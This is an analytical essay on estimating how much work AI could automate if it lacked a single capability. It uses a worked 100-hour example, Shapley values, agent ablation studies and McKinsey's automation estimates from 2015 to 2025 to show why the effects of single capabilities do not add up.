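# Estimating how much work AI could automate if one capability were missing, and the limits of reasoning from a single bottleneck

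## What does an estimate with one capability missing measure?

Economists who study automation and forecasters who try to predict when it will happen often ask how much work would still need people if AI could do everything a person can except one thing. The missing ability might be learning on the job, handling physical objects or reading other people's moods. The answer is usually a percentage, and people treat it as a measure of how much that ability matters.

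Estimates of how much work AI could automate are hard to compare because they may count tasks or jobs, and may start from today's systems or from an imagined system missing only one capability. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do can therefore give very different percentages.

### Tasks, jobs and capabilities

The vocabulary comes from labour economics. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defined a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. He distinguished the two because the match between skills and tasks changes. At airports, for example, machines now issue boarding passes and assign seats, and the same technology lets gate agents rebook passengers more quickly. An occupation, such as gate agent or tax preparer, is a bundle of tasks, and a job is one person's post in an occupation.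 A capability is an ability that tasks require, such as understanding language or fine motor control.

Most tasks require several capabilities. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised 2026) uses the example of preparing a tax return, which involves gathering the client's documents, computing the taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. A system that computes the taxable income perfectly but cannot get missing receipts from the client cannot finish preparing the return.

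The simplest way to make this exact is to give every task *t* a set of required capabilities, R(t), and to assume that a system can do the task only if it has all of them. If h(t) is the time that people spend on the task, then the work that a system with capabilities C could do is

W(C) = the sum of h(t) over all tasks for which R(t) lies wholly within C.

Raters have trouble filling in R(t) in practice. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked computer scientists to rate AI on nine occupational tasks, capability by capability, using a list of 18 capabilities from the consultancy McKinsey. In the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, the researchers calculated the share of each task's required capabilities on which AI matched the human requirement, but acknowledged that AI might have most of them and still be unable to do the task. The computer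 scientists found the list confusing and saw little point, for instance, in separating navigation from mobility. They also could not tell what "human-level" meant on the rating scale.

The size of any estimate with one capability missing depends on how broadly the estimator defines that capability. Taking away "physical action" removes far more work than taking away "fine motor control".

### O\*NET, the list of what people do

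An estimator also needs a list of tasks. Most use O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) calls it the most widely used source for this kind of analysis. According to O\*NET's overview, it holds data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, which its analysts group into over 2,000 "detailed work activities" and then into 41 general ones. The August 2026 release has data from workers and occupational experts for 912 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

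The estimator judges whether a given system could do each entry on the list, then weights the entries and adds them up. Panels of experts used to make these judgements, but now language models often do. Dominski and colleagues had one model split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks, each with a share of the task's time, and then had three models rate every subtask. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) prompts a model to break a task into two to five subtasks and label the whole task by its "bottleneck", defined in the prompt as whatever dominates the worker's time. But a bottleneck is normally the step that limits the result, and authorising a tax return can be that step even if it takes two minutes.

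Autor, who has used O\*NET a good deal, described himself as "at best only moderately comfortable" with it. O\*NET assigns the same tasks to everyone in an occupation. Its rating scales are also vague. One places "understanding why a client is unhappy with a product" below "evaluating the performance of a computer system", and it is hard to see what measure would rank them that way. O\*NET also describes work at one point in time, while work keeps changing.

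The scores in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) barely change between the November 2021 and May 2026 versions of the database. The correlation across occupations is 0.996 for one score and 0.998 for the other. This is good evidence that the choice of version has little effect on how occupations rank. It is weaker evidence that the work itself did not change, because a slowly updated database would give the same result.

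### Four systems to start from

Four different systems come up in these discussions, and arguments often slide from one to another:

- AI as it stands, with all its present gaps. Call its capabilities S.
- AI as it stands plus one new capability *c*, or S + c.
- AI with everything a person can do except *c*, or A − c.
- AI with everything, A, which can by definition do all the work there is.

A missing-one estimate measures W(A) − W(A − c), the work that AI could no longer automate if a system with every capability (A) lost one of them (c). An added-one estimate measures W(S + c) − W(S), the additional work that AI could automate if today's systems (S) gained c but kept their other gaps. The two can differ because a task that today's AI fails both for lack of c and for another reason counts in the missing-one estimate but not in the added-one estimate.

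Published figures often belong to neither kind. The best-known recent one is from McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025), which estimates that existing technology, including technology shown only in a laboratory, could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. McKinsey calls this technical automation potential and stresses that it is not a forecast of job losses. The figure describes AI as it stands, but McKinsey also broke the hours down in a way that allows a rough version of both estimates for one group of capabilities, the social and emotional ones. The table gives percentages of all US work hours in 2024.

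| Kind of work | Automatable today | of which needs social and emotional capabilities | Not automatable today | of which needs social and emotional capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical | 44 | 8 | 21 | 15 |
| Physical | 13 | 1 | 22 | 8 |

If AI could do everything except work that needs social and emotional capabilities, 32% of all hours (8 + 15 + 1 + 8) would be out of its reach. This is the missing-one estimate. If today's AI instead gained those capabilities in full, it could do at most 23 points more (15 + 8), and probably fewer, since some of those hours, presumably including much of the physical part, also need something else it lacks. Another 20 points of today's shortfall have nothing to do with social and emotional capabilities and would remain out of reach.

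Forecasters also seldom say whether a "missing" capability is absent or stuck at today's level. Hours that need social and emotional capabilities make up 32% in the table, but 9 points of that already count as automatable, so today's systems must have those capabilities to some degree. If "missing" means stuck at today's level, the 32% falls to 23% at most.

An added-one estimate goes out of date with every generation of models, because each generation changes its starting point. Dominski and colleagues rated the same tasks against four stages of AI, and the average score across occupations rose from about 12 out of 100 before generative AI to 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents. A missing-one estimate depends only on the work and the definition of the capability, so new models don't make it out of date. But nobody can check it, because it describes a system that does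 not exist.

### Tasks, hours, jobs and output

Suppose an office has ten employees, and each spends half the week drafting letters and half meeting clients. A system that drafts letters perfectly could do half of the office's work, but it couldn't do any employee's whole job. The firm might keep five people who only meet clients, or keep all ten and see twice as many clients. In a second office, five employees only draft letters and five only meet clients. The system could do half of the work there too, but that half makes up five whole jobs.

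National figures show the same gap between tasks and occupations. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, considered a world in which AI does all remote work and nothing else, where remote work is whatever a person can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. He had a language model label every task in O\*NET, and it classified 34% as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

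Barnett compares his study with an earlier one by Dingel and Neiman, which classified whole occupations and found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages, so their share of jobs differed from their share of pay. Barnett counts far fewer fully remote occupations, and he guesses that this is because the pandemic, which prompted the earlier study, had relaxed people's standards for what works remotely.

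McKinsey's figure looks even stranger next to these, because McKinsey classes about two-thirds of US work hours as nonphysical. Some of the difference comes from measuring hours rather than tasks, but some must come from how the two define the missing capability. For example, a teacher explaining fractions in a classroom does little physical work, but she isn't working from home.

None of these shares can be converted directly into a change in employment. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes how Frey and Osborne's study, which scored 702 US occupations as wholes and became famous for its figure of 47% at high risk, drew as much criticism of its methods as press attention. Radiology is the usual cautionary example. McKinsey reports that the number of US radiologists grew by about 3% a year from 2017 to 2024, while AI for reading scans advanced quickly.

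Dominski and colleagues offer a broader check. They rate 41% of tasks at 50 or more at the agent stage. Yet between early 2023 and early 2026, occupations whose scores had risen more did not lose a statistically significant amount of employment relative to the others. The number of workers under 30 in them did fall, by about 8% for each standard deviation of the rise in scores. Comparing occupations would miss a loss that hit all of them equally, and agents had been in wide use for only two quarters when the data ended.

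The change in economic output is another separate quantity. Estimating it from a share of tasks requires an assumption about how easily work that has become cheap can substitute for other work. Depending on that assumption alone, Barnett's 34% implies anything from a doubling of US output to a more than tenfold rise.

### What people use the estimates for

These estimates can help rank research problems. A laboratory deciding what to work on next needs the added-one estimate, because it has to build on the system it has. Estimates can also help judge how much a known weakness matters, but the choice of starting point can determine the answer without anyone noticing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he attributed this mainly to the models' inability to learn on the job. His guess is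 about current AI, while his explanation is a claim about what adding one capability would change. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the explanation. He thought that something else currently limits AI on most useful tasks, and that this was probably why developers were not trying harder to make deployed models learn.

Forecasters also use such estimates to predict when work will be automated. If the missing-one estimate for a capability is large, most of that work can't be automated until AI has the capability, however fast everything else improves, so the forecast depends on when that capability arrives. A large added-one estimate instead suggests that a lot of work will be automated soon after the capability arrives.

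### All else fixed

Every estimate of this kind changes one capability and holds everything else fixed. It assumes that the system's other capabilities stay the same, though they usually change with each new generation of models. It also assumes that those other capabilities cannot substitute for the missing one.

Such an estimate also assumes that the organisation of work stays the same. McKinsey says it determined the capabilities each activity needs from how people perform the activity now, but a machine may not need the same capabilities. The OECD's experts repeatedly had the same difficulty, because a robot that works in a factory may fail in a private home, and nobody had told them how far the employer would rearrange the surroundings to suit the machine.

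Firms do rearrange work. McKinsey concluded from its own case studies that the largest gains come from redesigning whole workflows, not from automating single tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises recent theory in which jobs are bundles of tasks that firms combine and split as coordination costs change. If so, the order of tasks matters as well as their number. AI can take over consecutive steps more easily than the same steps scattered among others that need a person. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) raises this point against every score that treats tasks as independent.

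Finally, the estimate assumes that people keep doing the tasks they do today. Autor calls the difficulty with this the counterfactual problem. What a worker earns in a task depends on who else is doing it, so when machines take over some tasks and the people who did them move to others, the pay and value of those other tasks change too. An estimate based on today's hours leaves out these changes. That may do little harm over a year or two, but the evidence is against assuming that tasks stay fixed for longer. Studies of German survey data, which Autor reviews, found that most of the change in the tasks people performed between 1979 and 1999 happened within detailed occupations, among workers whose job titles had stayed the same.

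## Why do the effects of single capabilities not add up?

Suppose that learning on the job would let an AI system do 25 more hours of work in every 100, and that dexterity would let it do 15 more. Having both may add far more than 40, because some tasks need both capabilities and neither figure includes them. It may also add less, if either capability alone is enough for some tasks, because both figures would include those tasks.

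### A hundred hours of work

Let V(S) be the hours of work that a system with the set of capabilities S can do. This is the same quantity as W, written with V as in game theory, but S can now be any set of capabilities, not only the set that today's AI has. A task's hours still count toward V(S) only if the system meets all the task's requirements.

Take 100 hours of work, all of which need reasoning. Some also need on-the-job learning, dexterity or both.

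| What the work needs | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 20 |
| Reasoning and learning | 25 |
| Reasoning and dexterity | 15 |
| Reasoning, learning and dexterity | 40 |

A system with only reasoning can do 20 of the 100 hours of work. Adding learning raises this to 45, adding dexterity instead raises it to 35, and adding both raises it to 100. So learning alone adds 25 hours and dexterity alone adds 15, but together they add 80.

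Removing learning from the full system leaves only the 35 hours of work that need nothing beyond reasoning and dexterity, a loss of 65 hours. Removing dexterity instead leaves 45 hours, a loss of 55.

The single gains sum to 40 hours, the single losses sum to 120, and the joint effect is 80. The totals differ because 40 hours of work need all three capabilities. Adding only learning or only dexterity doesn't unlock those hours, so the sum of the gains omits them, but removing either one blocks them, so the sum of the losses counts them twice.

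The interaction term measures the difference:

V(reasoning, learning, dexterity) − V(reasoning, learning) − V(reasoning, dexterity) + V(reasoning) = 100 − 45 − 35 + 20 = 40.

The interaction term measures how much more learning is worth to a system that has dexterity (65 hours) than to one that doesn't (25 hours), which is a difference of 40 hours. The difference is the same for dexterity, which is worth 55 hours with learning and 15 without. A positive term means the two capabilities are complements, and a negative one means they are substitutes. If the term is zero, the gains add up.

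Estimates of the work lost when one capability is missing therefore can't be added together as shares of a total. In this example, losing reasoning would rule out automating all 100 hours, losing learning would rule out 65, and losing dexterity would rule out 55. These losses sum to 220 hours because the same hour can depend on several capabilities. A finding that 65% of work depends on learning is therefore compatible with a finding that 55% depends on dexterity.

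### Dividing up the joint effect

People often want one number per capability anyway, and the Shapley value is a standard way to get it. Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, introduced it to measure what each player's participation is worth when players can earn more by working together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

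A capability's value is the amount of work it adds when capabilities are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. If reasoning is already present, learning and dexterity can be added in only two orders. Learning adds 25 hours if it comes first and 65 if it comes second, for an average of 45. Dexterity adds 15 hours if it comes first and 55 if it comes second, for an average of 35. The two values sum to the joint effect of 80 hours.

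With *n* capabilities, the value of capability *i* is

φ(i) = the sum, over every set S that does not contain i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i added) − V(S) ],

where |S| is the number of capabilities in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. When every task needs all the capabilities on its list, there is a shortcut that gives the same result: divide each task's hours equally among the capabilities it needs. Here, learning and dexterity each get 20 of the 40 hours that they unlock together.

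Dividing those hours equally, with 20 credited to learning, is a convention, since a system that lacks either capability can do none of them. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) calls the value an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects, and it makes sense for someone who has no idea which capability will come first. But a laboratory usually knows what its system can already do. Learning adds 25 hours if the system only reasons and 65 if it also has dexterity, so no laboratory would gain the 45 hours given by the Shapley value.

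The value also depends on how the estimator lists the capabilities. Suppose we split dexterity into gripping and fine motor control, and every task that needs one also needs the other. The work is the same, but we now divide the 40 hours among three capabilities instead of two. Learning falls from 45 to 38.3, while the two halves of dexterity get 20.8 each, or 41.7 together, so dexterity now ranks above learning. If we instead keep dexterity whole but count reasoning as a capability that arrives at random, rather than taking it as given, learning falls from 45 to 25.8.

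### The order in which gaps close

Suppose an AI system has five gaps, and each independently blocks half of all tasks. The system can do only the tasks that no gap blocks, which make up (1/2)^5, or about 3.1%, of the total. Each time developers close a gap, this share doubles.

| Gaps still open | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks the system can do (%) | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

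Closing the first gap adds about 3 percentage points, and closing the last adds 50. The gaps are assumed to be identical, so the difference comes entirely from the order in which they are closed. Each gap therefore has an added-one estimate of about 3 points, a missing-one estimate of 50 points, and a Shapley value of 19.4 points.

The order in which developers close the gaps affects how important each capability seems. The first one they add may seem hardly to matter, while the last may seem to be the key to automation, although it did no more than the other four. The same applies to the disagreement between Patel and Greenblatt about learning on the job. If Greenblatt is right that something else limits AI on most useful tasks today, adding learning now would help little, but it could still help a great deal once developers have fixed the other problem.

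The steep rise in the table depends on the assumption that the gaps are independent. If each of the five gaps blocked a separate tenth of tasks, the system could do half of all tasks from the start, and closing each gap would add 10 percentage points, whatever the order. At the other extreme, all five gaps could block the same half of tasks. Closing the first four would then add nothing, and closing the last would add 50 points. An estimator therefore needs to know which gaps block the same tasks, as well as how many tasks each gap blocks.

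### When either of two methods will do

Now suppose that 30 hours of work require memory, which a system can get either by keeping searchable notes or by having its developers update the model with what it has learned. The system can do none of this work without at least one of these methods. Either one is enough for all 30 hours, so adding the second doesn't increase the total.

If a system has both methods, removing either one loses no hours of automated work, but removing both loses all 30. Adding either method to a system with neither gains 30 hours. The single losses therefore sum to 0 and the single gains to 60, while the joint effect is 30. The interaction term is 30 − 30 − 30 + 0 = −30 hours, and each method has a Shapley value of 15 hours.

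Engineers often remove the parts of a system one at a time to see which matter. In this case, they would find that removing either method alone makes no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the system doesn't need memory.

A list of required capabilities can't show that either of two capabilities would be enough. For example, a task may depend on remembering what a client said last month, which a system could do by learning on the job or perhaps by keeping notes. The estimator has to choose whether to list learning or only remembering as the requirement. Listing learning rules out workarounds such as notes before anyone has looked for them. Whether notes can replace learning in a given job is a separate, empirical question.

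Two capabilities can also be complements in some tasks and substitutes in others. If the interaction term is +40 hours in one group of tasks and −30 hours in another, the total is only +10 hours. An estimator who has only the totals could wrongly conclude that the two capabilities are nearly independent.

### Changing one thing at a time

Statisticians have long known about this problem from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's result depends on each of its inputs. The most popular method changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against this method.

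If each input can range from a low to a high value, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of more fill a higher-dimensional cube. Someone who starts in the centre and changes one input at a time never leaves the largest circle or ball that fits inside. The circle fills 79% of the square and the ball fills 52% of the cube, but with ten inputs the ball fills only 0.25%. Saltelli (2016) concludes that the usual one-at-a-time analysis of a ten-input model leaves the other 99.75% unexplored, which he compares to "total blindness".

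*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% of them did not properly explore combinations of inputs.

Similarly, a forecaster who makes both an added-one and a missing-one estimate for each of ten capabilities looks at 22 of the 1,024 possible combinations. The geometric argument shows how much goes unexplored, but not how large the resulting error is. If the effects added up, changing one thing at a time would give exactly the right answer, so "total blindness" seems too strong as a general description.

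Researchers who build AI agents can test every combination of a few components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to a language model to turn it into an agent: planning instructions, access to tools, a working memory, a prompt to reason step by step and a prompt to review the work so far.

In the 100-hour example, V can never fall when the system gains a capability, but in Liu's agents extra components sometimes lowered the score. Liu tested a small version of the language model Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. With tools alone it scored 0.233 out of 1, averaged over ten runs, and with all five components it scored 0.177. On GSM8K, a test of maths problems, it scored 0.22 with tools alone, 0.43 with tools and the two prompts for reasoning and review, and 0.24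 with the full set.

Whether an addition helped or hurt could also depend on the model. When the models already had tools, adding the review prompt lowered the small model's HotpotQA score by 0.072 and raised a larger model's by the same amount.

Liu's analysis also contains the best evidence that the effects do add up. An additive model, which gives each component one fixed effect, explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for every pair of components worsened its predictions for held-out combinations. Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive and that developers can assess components separately.

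I would put less weight on the 92% than that, because one component dominates the results.

The average score was 0.204 for combinations with tools and 0.043 for those without, so almost any model that includes tools would fit well. The scores are also noisy. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the single run that covered all 32 combinations, but averaged 0.233 over ten runs.

The strongest model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 0.395 and 0.398 whether it had one component or all five. Perhaps it already reasons step by step and checks its work without a prompt, so the extra components duplicate what it can do. The components are mostly instructions in a prompt, which are very different from dexterity or months of experience in a job, so the size of the interactions in Liu's agents is weak evidence of how large interactions are in the economy.

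In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to a forecaster's question. They divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and ran each on a weak model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They then swapped in a stronger model for all 16 combinations of modules and calculated Shapley values from the success rates. A "missing" capability here is one kept at the weak model's level rather than removed. They report that modules with high Shapley values reliably improved performance when combined.

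### Where the inputs come from

Testing every combination of the 18 capabilities on McKinsey's list would require 262,144 systems. An analyst can calculate V for every combination from the hours and requirements of each task, without building any of these systems. The results are only as accurate as the ratings of what each task requires and what AI can do.

The OECD exercise of 2022 shows that such ratings can be unreliable. In July, 12 computer scientists rated how confident they were that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks as a whole. The tasks came from German and US vocational tests and included giving a manicure and designing a technical product. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. A majority of the experts thought AI could do four of the tasks and a majority thought it could not do five others, but there was no majority on the remaining four. One expert's confidence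 averaged 30% across the 13 tasks, while another's averaged 73%.

In September the experts rated nine of the same tasks again, this time by capability. The OECD picked the capabilities that seemed most relevant to each task, and the experts graded both AI's level and the level a person would need. The two sets of ratings matched for some tasks but not for others.

Part of the mismatch may come from scoring each task by the share of its required capabilities at which AI was good enough. In the 100-hour example, a system with reasoning alone would score 53% by this method, although it could do only 20 hours of the work. Adding learning would raise the score to 79%, although the system could do only 45 hours. Because the method gives partial credit for tasks the system cannot finish, the effects of single capabilities always add up. The score equals the sum of the Shapley values of the capabilities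 the system has.

Unclear questions must also explain some of the mismatch, since some experts searched the internet to find out what a task involved. The experts also pointed out that errors build up when a system carries out several steps in a row, so a system may have every required capability and still fail, which V(S) leaves out. The OECD concluded that raters would have to judge the capabilities both singly and in combination, and decided to look for other uses for the occupational tasks. The exercise took place before ChatGPT, so its ratings of AI are out of date, but the difficulty of combining ratings remains.

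Other widely used measures also add up the effects of separate capabilities. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one by Felten and colleagues, who asked 2,000 crowd workers which of 52 human abilities each of ten AI applications could be used for. They combined the answers into scores for 774 occupations. An occupation can score high even if AI lacks an ability that every task in the occupation requires.

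*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) starts from occupations' exposure to AI and looks for the skills associated with high exposure. It compares ratings based on a written rubric with ratings based on simulations. At a moderate threshold, both sets of ratings associate high exposure with the same skills, chiefly writing, reading comprehension, critical thinking and speaking. At a high threshold they diverge, and the simulation-based ratings no longer single out occupations defined by any one skill. One would expect this if AI had to meet many requirements at once to score high. But skills tend to occur together in the same occupations, so these correlations can't show which skills a task needs.

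Dominski and colleagues come closest to rating the same work under different sets of capabilities. They had three language models rate each subtask at each stage of AI on three questions: how much of the time AI could save, whether it could complete the subtask alone, and whether people would keep an advantage. The score is the average of the three answers, with the last one reverse-scored.

The tax return example shows how much the unit of work matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that AI agents could complete four of the six subtasks alone, and that no earlier stage of AI could complete any of them. Those four take 80% of the time. The other two are talking to the client and authorising the return. The arrival of agents therefore makes 80% of the work automatable if we count subtasks by the time they take, but none of it if we count only finished returns.

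Dividing work into smaller units generally brings the effects closer to adding up, because each unit needs fewer capabilities. In the 100-hour example, suppose the 40 hours that need all three capabilities could be split into 20 that need reasoning and learning and 20 that need reasoning and dexterity. Learning would then add 45 hours and dexterity 35, whichever came first, and the interaction term would be zero. But splitting the work this way helps only if a person and a machine can easily pass the pieces back and forth.

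Dominski and colleagues also had the same models rate each task as a whole. The table gives the average scores out of 100 at the agent stage.

| Rater | Rated by subtask | Rated as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.7 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 40.9 | 38.9 |

All three models gave lower scores to whole tasks. The lower scores may reflect how one difficult part can hold up the rest, but the table is weak evidence for this. The prompt for whole tasks also asked for percentages, not for a verdict on whether AI could finish the task. The gap is 14.5 points for one model and 2 for another, which suggests that it depends a good deal on how each model assigns scores. The two methods ranked tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.87.

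Models usually agree on how tasks rank but disagree on how high to score them. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave the same subtasks an average of 27.3, and Dominski and colleagues left it out of their score. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models gave a zero to almost the same share of tasks, about 43%, but one scored the remaining tasks higher, averaging 59.6 against 52 for the other two. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages the scores of eight models because of such differences.

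Averaging is good enough for ranking occupations. Estimating the effect of removing or adding one capability depends on the actual scores, and even more on the differences between systems' scores. The raters do worse at these. Among the three models that Dominski and colleagues used, GPT gave the highest scores to AI before chatbots and the lowest to agents, while Claude did the reverse, so these two disagreed most about how much agents had added.

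Even a reliable figure for that step would measure several capabilities together. The models received a description of the agent stage that included using tools, correcting errors, working for hours or days and coordinating several agents. The rise in the average score from 36 to 45 is the combined effect of adding all of these to a system that could already reason. The prompts also required that a score never fall from one stage to the next, so the scores could not show the kind of interference that Liu found.

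## What happened when machines gained natural language?

In 2015 three McKinsey consultants estimated how much more work machines could do if they gained one more capability, understanding language as well as an average person. McKinsey now says machines reached that level in 2023.

In *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) assessed how much each of about 2,000 work activities from O\*NET requires of 18 capabilities, including sensing emotion, understanding language, creativity, fine motor skills and navigation. They compared these requirements with the best technology then available, and adjusted them for occupations where people work in unpredictable settings. They concluded that existing technology could automate 45% of the activities that people in the US are paid to perform, which account for about $2 trillion a year in wages. If machines understood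 language at the median human level, another 13% could be automated.

The article calls these figures shares of activities, but they are probably shares of working time, because its chart of individual occupations measures time. Technology could take over fewer than 5% of occupations entirely, although it could do at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations.

### How much work needs creativity or a sense of emotion?

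Chui and colleagues were also surprised by how few US work activities need creativity or the ability to sense emotion, two of the capabilities that seemed hardest to automate. Only 4% need creativity at the median human level, and 29% need that level of skill at sensing emotion.

Each count is a rough estimate of how much work a system couldn't do if it lacked only that capability. A system that could do everything except be creative would fail at only 4% of the work. But we can't use the 29% for emotion to estimate how much more work 2015 technology could have done if it had been able to read feelings, because much of that work may also have needed language.

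The counts also depend on the threshold. The 4% excludes activities that need only a little creativity, less than the median person has. There could be many of these, such as answering a customer's odd question about a product.

The share of time a task takes is also a poor measure of its importance. The article gives the example of an interior designer, who takes measurements, draws illustrations and orders materials as well as thinking up the design. If thinking up the design took only 5% of the designer's time, the rest of the work would still be worth little to a client without it.

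The estimated share of work that requires emotional capabilities has changed little in ten years. In McKinsey Global Institute's 2025 figures, work that needs social and emotional capabilities makes up 32% of US hours. We would expect this stability from an estimate of how much work depends on a single missing capability. But the 2025 figure covers a whole group of capabilities and the 2015 figure covers only one, so the similarity may be partly luck.

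### What counts as existing technology

A footnote in the 2015 article defines "currently demonstrated technologies" as those that perform well and reliably enough to automate "one or more of the 18 capabilities", so a technology could count without carrying out any complete work activity. Some of these technologies were commercial products and others were research projects.

Chui and colleagues give three examples of machines that already matched or beat people. Quill, a program from the company Narrative Science, turned raw data into written reports. Amazon's Kiva robots moved goods around warehouses, and IBM's Watson suggested treatments for certain illnesses. No single machine did all three, but the method treats an activity that needs both writing and moving around as automatable if one machine can write and another can move. This assumes that engineers can combine capabilities from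 separate systems into one.

The example of 100 hours in the previous section shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose one machine has reasoning and learning, and another has reasoning and dexterity. Working separately, they can do 60 of the 100 hours of work, because neither can do the 40 hours that need all three capabilities. An estimator who pools their capabilities would count all 100 hours.

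McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) defines the automatable share of work as what machines could do "by integrating technologies that exist today", and acknowledges that building such solutions takes time. The assumption that these technologies can be integrated has probably become safer for office work, since one language model can now read, write, plan and retrieve information. It is still a strong assumption for robots, which have to combine these abilities with dexterity and balance in one machine.

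### The revisions of 2017, 2023 and 2025

The McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, repeated the exercise in 2017 and estimated that people spent about half their working time on activities that existing technology could automate. Its experts thought machines would match median human performance in understanding language in 2027 at the earliest. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, McKinsey moved that date up to the same year and raised the automatable share to between 60% and 70%. In 2025, it put the share at 57% of US work hours, with software agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13.

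| Published | Work covered | Share that existing technology could automate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US work activities | 45% |
| 2017 | Working time worldwide | about 50% |
| 2023 | Working time worldwide | 60–70% |
| 2025 | US work hours | 57% (late scenario), 65% (early scenario) |

The rise of 10 to 20 points between 2017 and 2023 is the closest thing to a test of the 2015 estimate. McKinsey attributes the rise largely to language, and the predicted 13 points fall within that range.

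This is weaker support than it looks, because the 2015 estimate changed one capability and held the rest fixed, while McKinsey's experts revised their ratings for a wide range of capabilities in 2023. The totals therefore don't show how much of the rise language alone would have produced. The two estimates also cover different workforces. McKinsey says its 2023 analysis looked at 850 occupations in 47 countries, whereas the 13-point estimate was for the US.

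Both numbers come from the same method. In 2015 the consultants calculated how many activities would become automatable if they changed one rating, and in 2023 they changed that rating and several others. Getting a similar number shows that the calculation is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that machines could do the work.

McKinsey also reported that activities requiring an understanding of natural language take up 25% of working time, and that some 40% of the activities people perform need at least a median human understanding of it. Both figures could be right if the first counts hours, the second counts activities, and the activities that need language take less time than others.

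Both figures are well above 13. If the counts are comparable across the years, much of the work that needed language in 2015 also needed something else that machines lacked, so language alone wouldn't have enabled machines to do it.

A chart in McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* shows the gains of 2023 by type of work. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of each type that technology could automate, and the last gives the difference.

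| Type of work | Without generative AI | With generative AI | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 24.5 | 58.5 | 34 |
| Managing | 15.5 | 49 | 33.5 |
| Dealing with stakeholders | 24 | 45 | 21 |
| Processing data | 73 | 90.5 | 17.5 |
| Collecting data | 68 | 79 | 11 |
| Unpredictable physical work | 45 | 46 | 1 |
| Predictable physical work | 72.5 | 73 | 0.5 |

The estimated share of physical work that could be automated hardly rose, because understanding instructions doesn't enable a machine to lay bricks. The largest rises were in expertise and management, which is why McKinsey expects generative AI to affect well-paid and educated workers most. In 2015 McKinsey had already estimated that technology could take over activities that fill more than 20% of a chief executive's time.

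The ranking changes if we look at the share of the remaining work that became automatable. In data processing, 27% of the work could not be automated before generative AI, which made 17.5 percentage points of that automatable, or about 65%. In applying expertise, it made 34 of the remaining 75.5 points automatable, or 45%. Language and the abilities that came with it were apparently more often the last capabilities missing in data processing than in expert work.

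### Why 57 does not confirm 45 plus 13

Adding the 13 points to McKinsey's original 2015 estimate of 45% gives 58% for the US. Ten years later, McKinsey's US estimate was 57%. The closeness of these figures doesn't by itself show that the 2015 estimate was right.

But the 57% comes from the more cautious end of the experts' estimates, which McKinsey calls the late scenario. McKinsey could instead have used the US figure from its early scenario, 65%, which would have looked much less like a confirmation.

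The choice of scenario also explains why the estimate seems to have fallen since 2023. In a note to its 2025 report, McKinsey Global Institute gives 60–70% as the early scenario for the whole world, which matches the range published in 2023. The 57% figure is a late scenario for one country.

Even with matching scenarios, the sum should not have matched the later estimate, because the 13 points were for language alone. Since 2015, machines have also become better at reasoning, interpreting images and carrying out tasks with many steps, as McKinsey describes in its 2025 report. If these advances made any more work automatable, the total should have passed 58%, unless language added less than 13 points or McKinsey judged the work more strictly in 2025.

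The ratings do seem to have changed. In the 2023 chart, technology could automate 46% of unpredictable physical work and 73% of predictable physical work. In 2025, 35 of every 100 hours needed physical capabilities, and robots could do 13 of those 35, or only 37%. Robots surely didn't get worse in two years, so the difference must come from the countries covered, the scenario or the way McKinsey sorts and rates physical work. Any of these could also change the total by several points.

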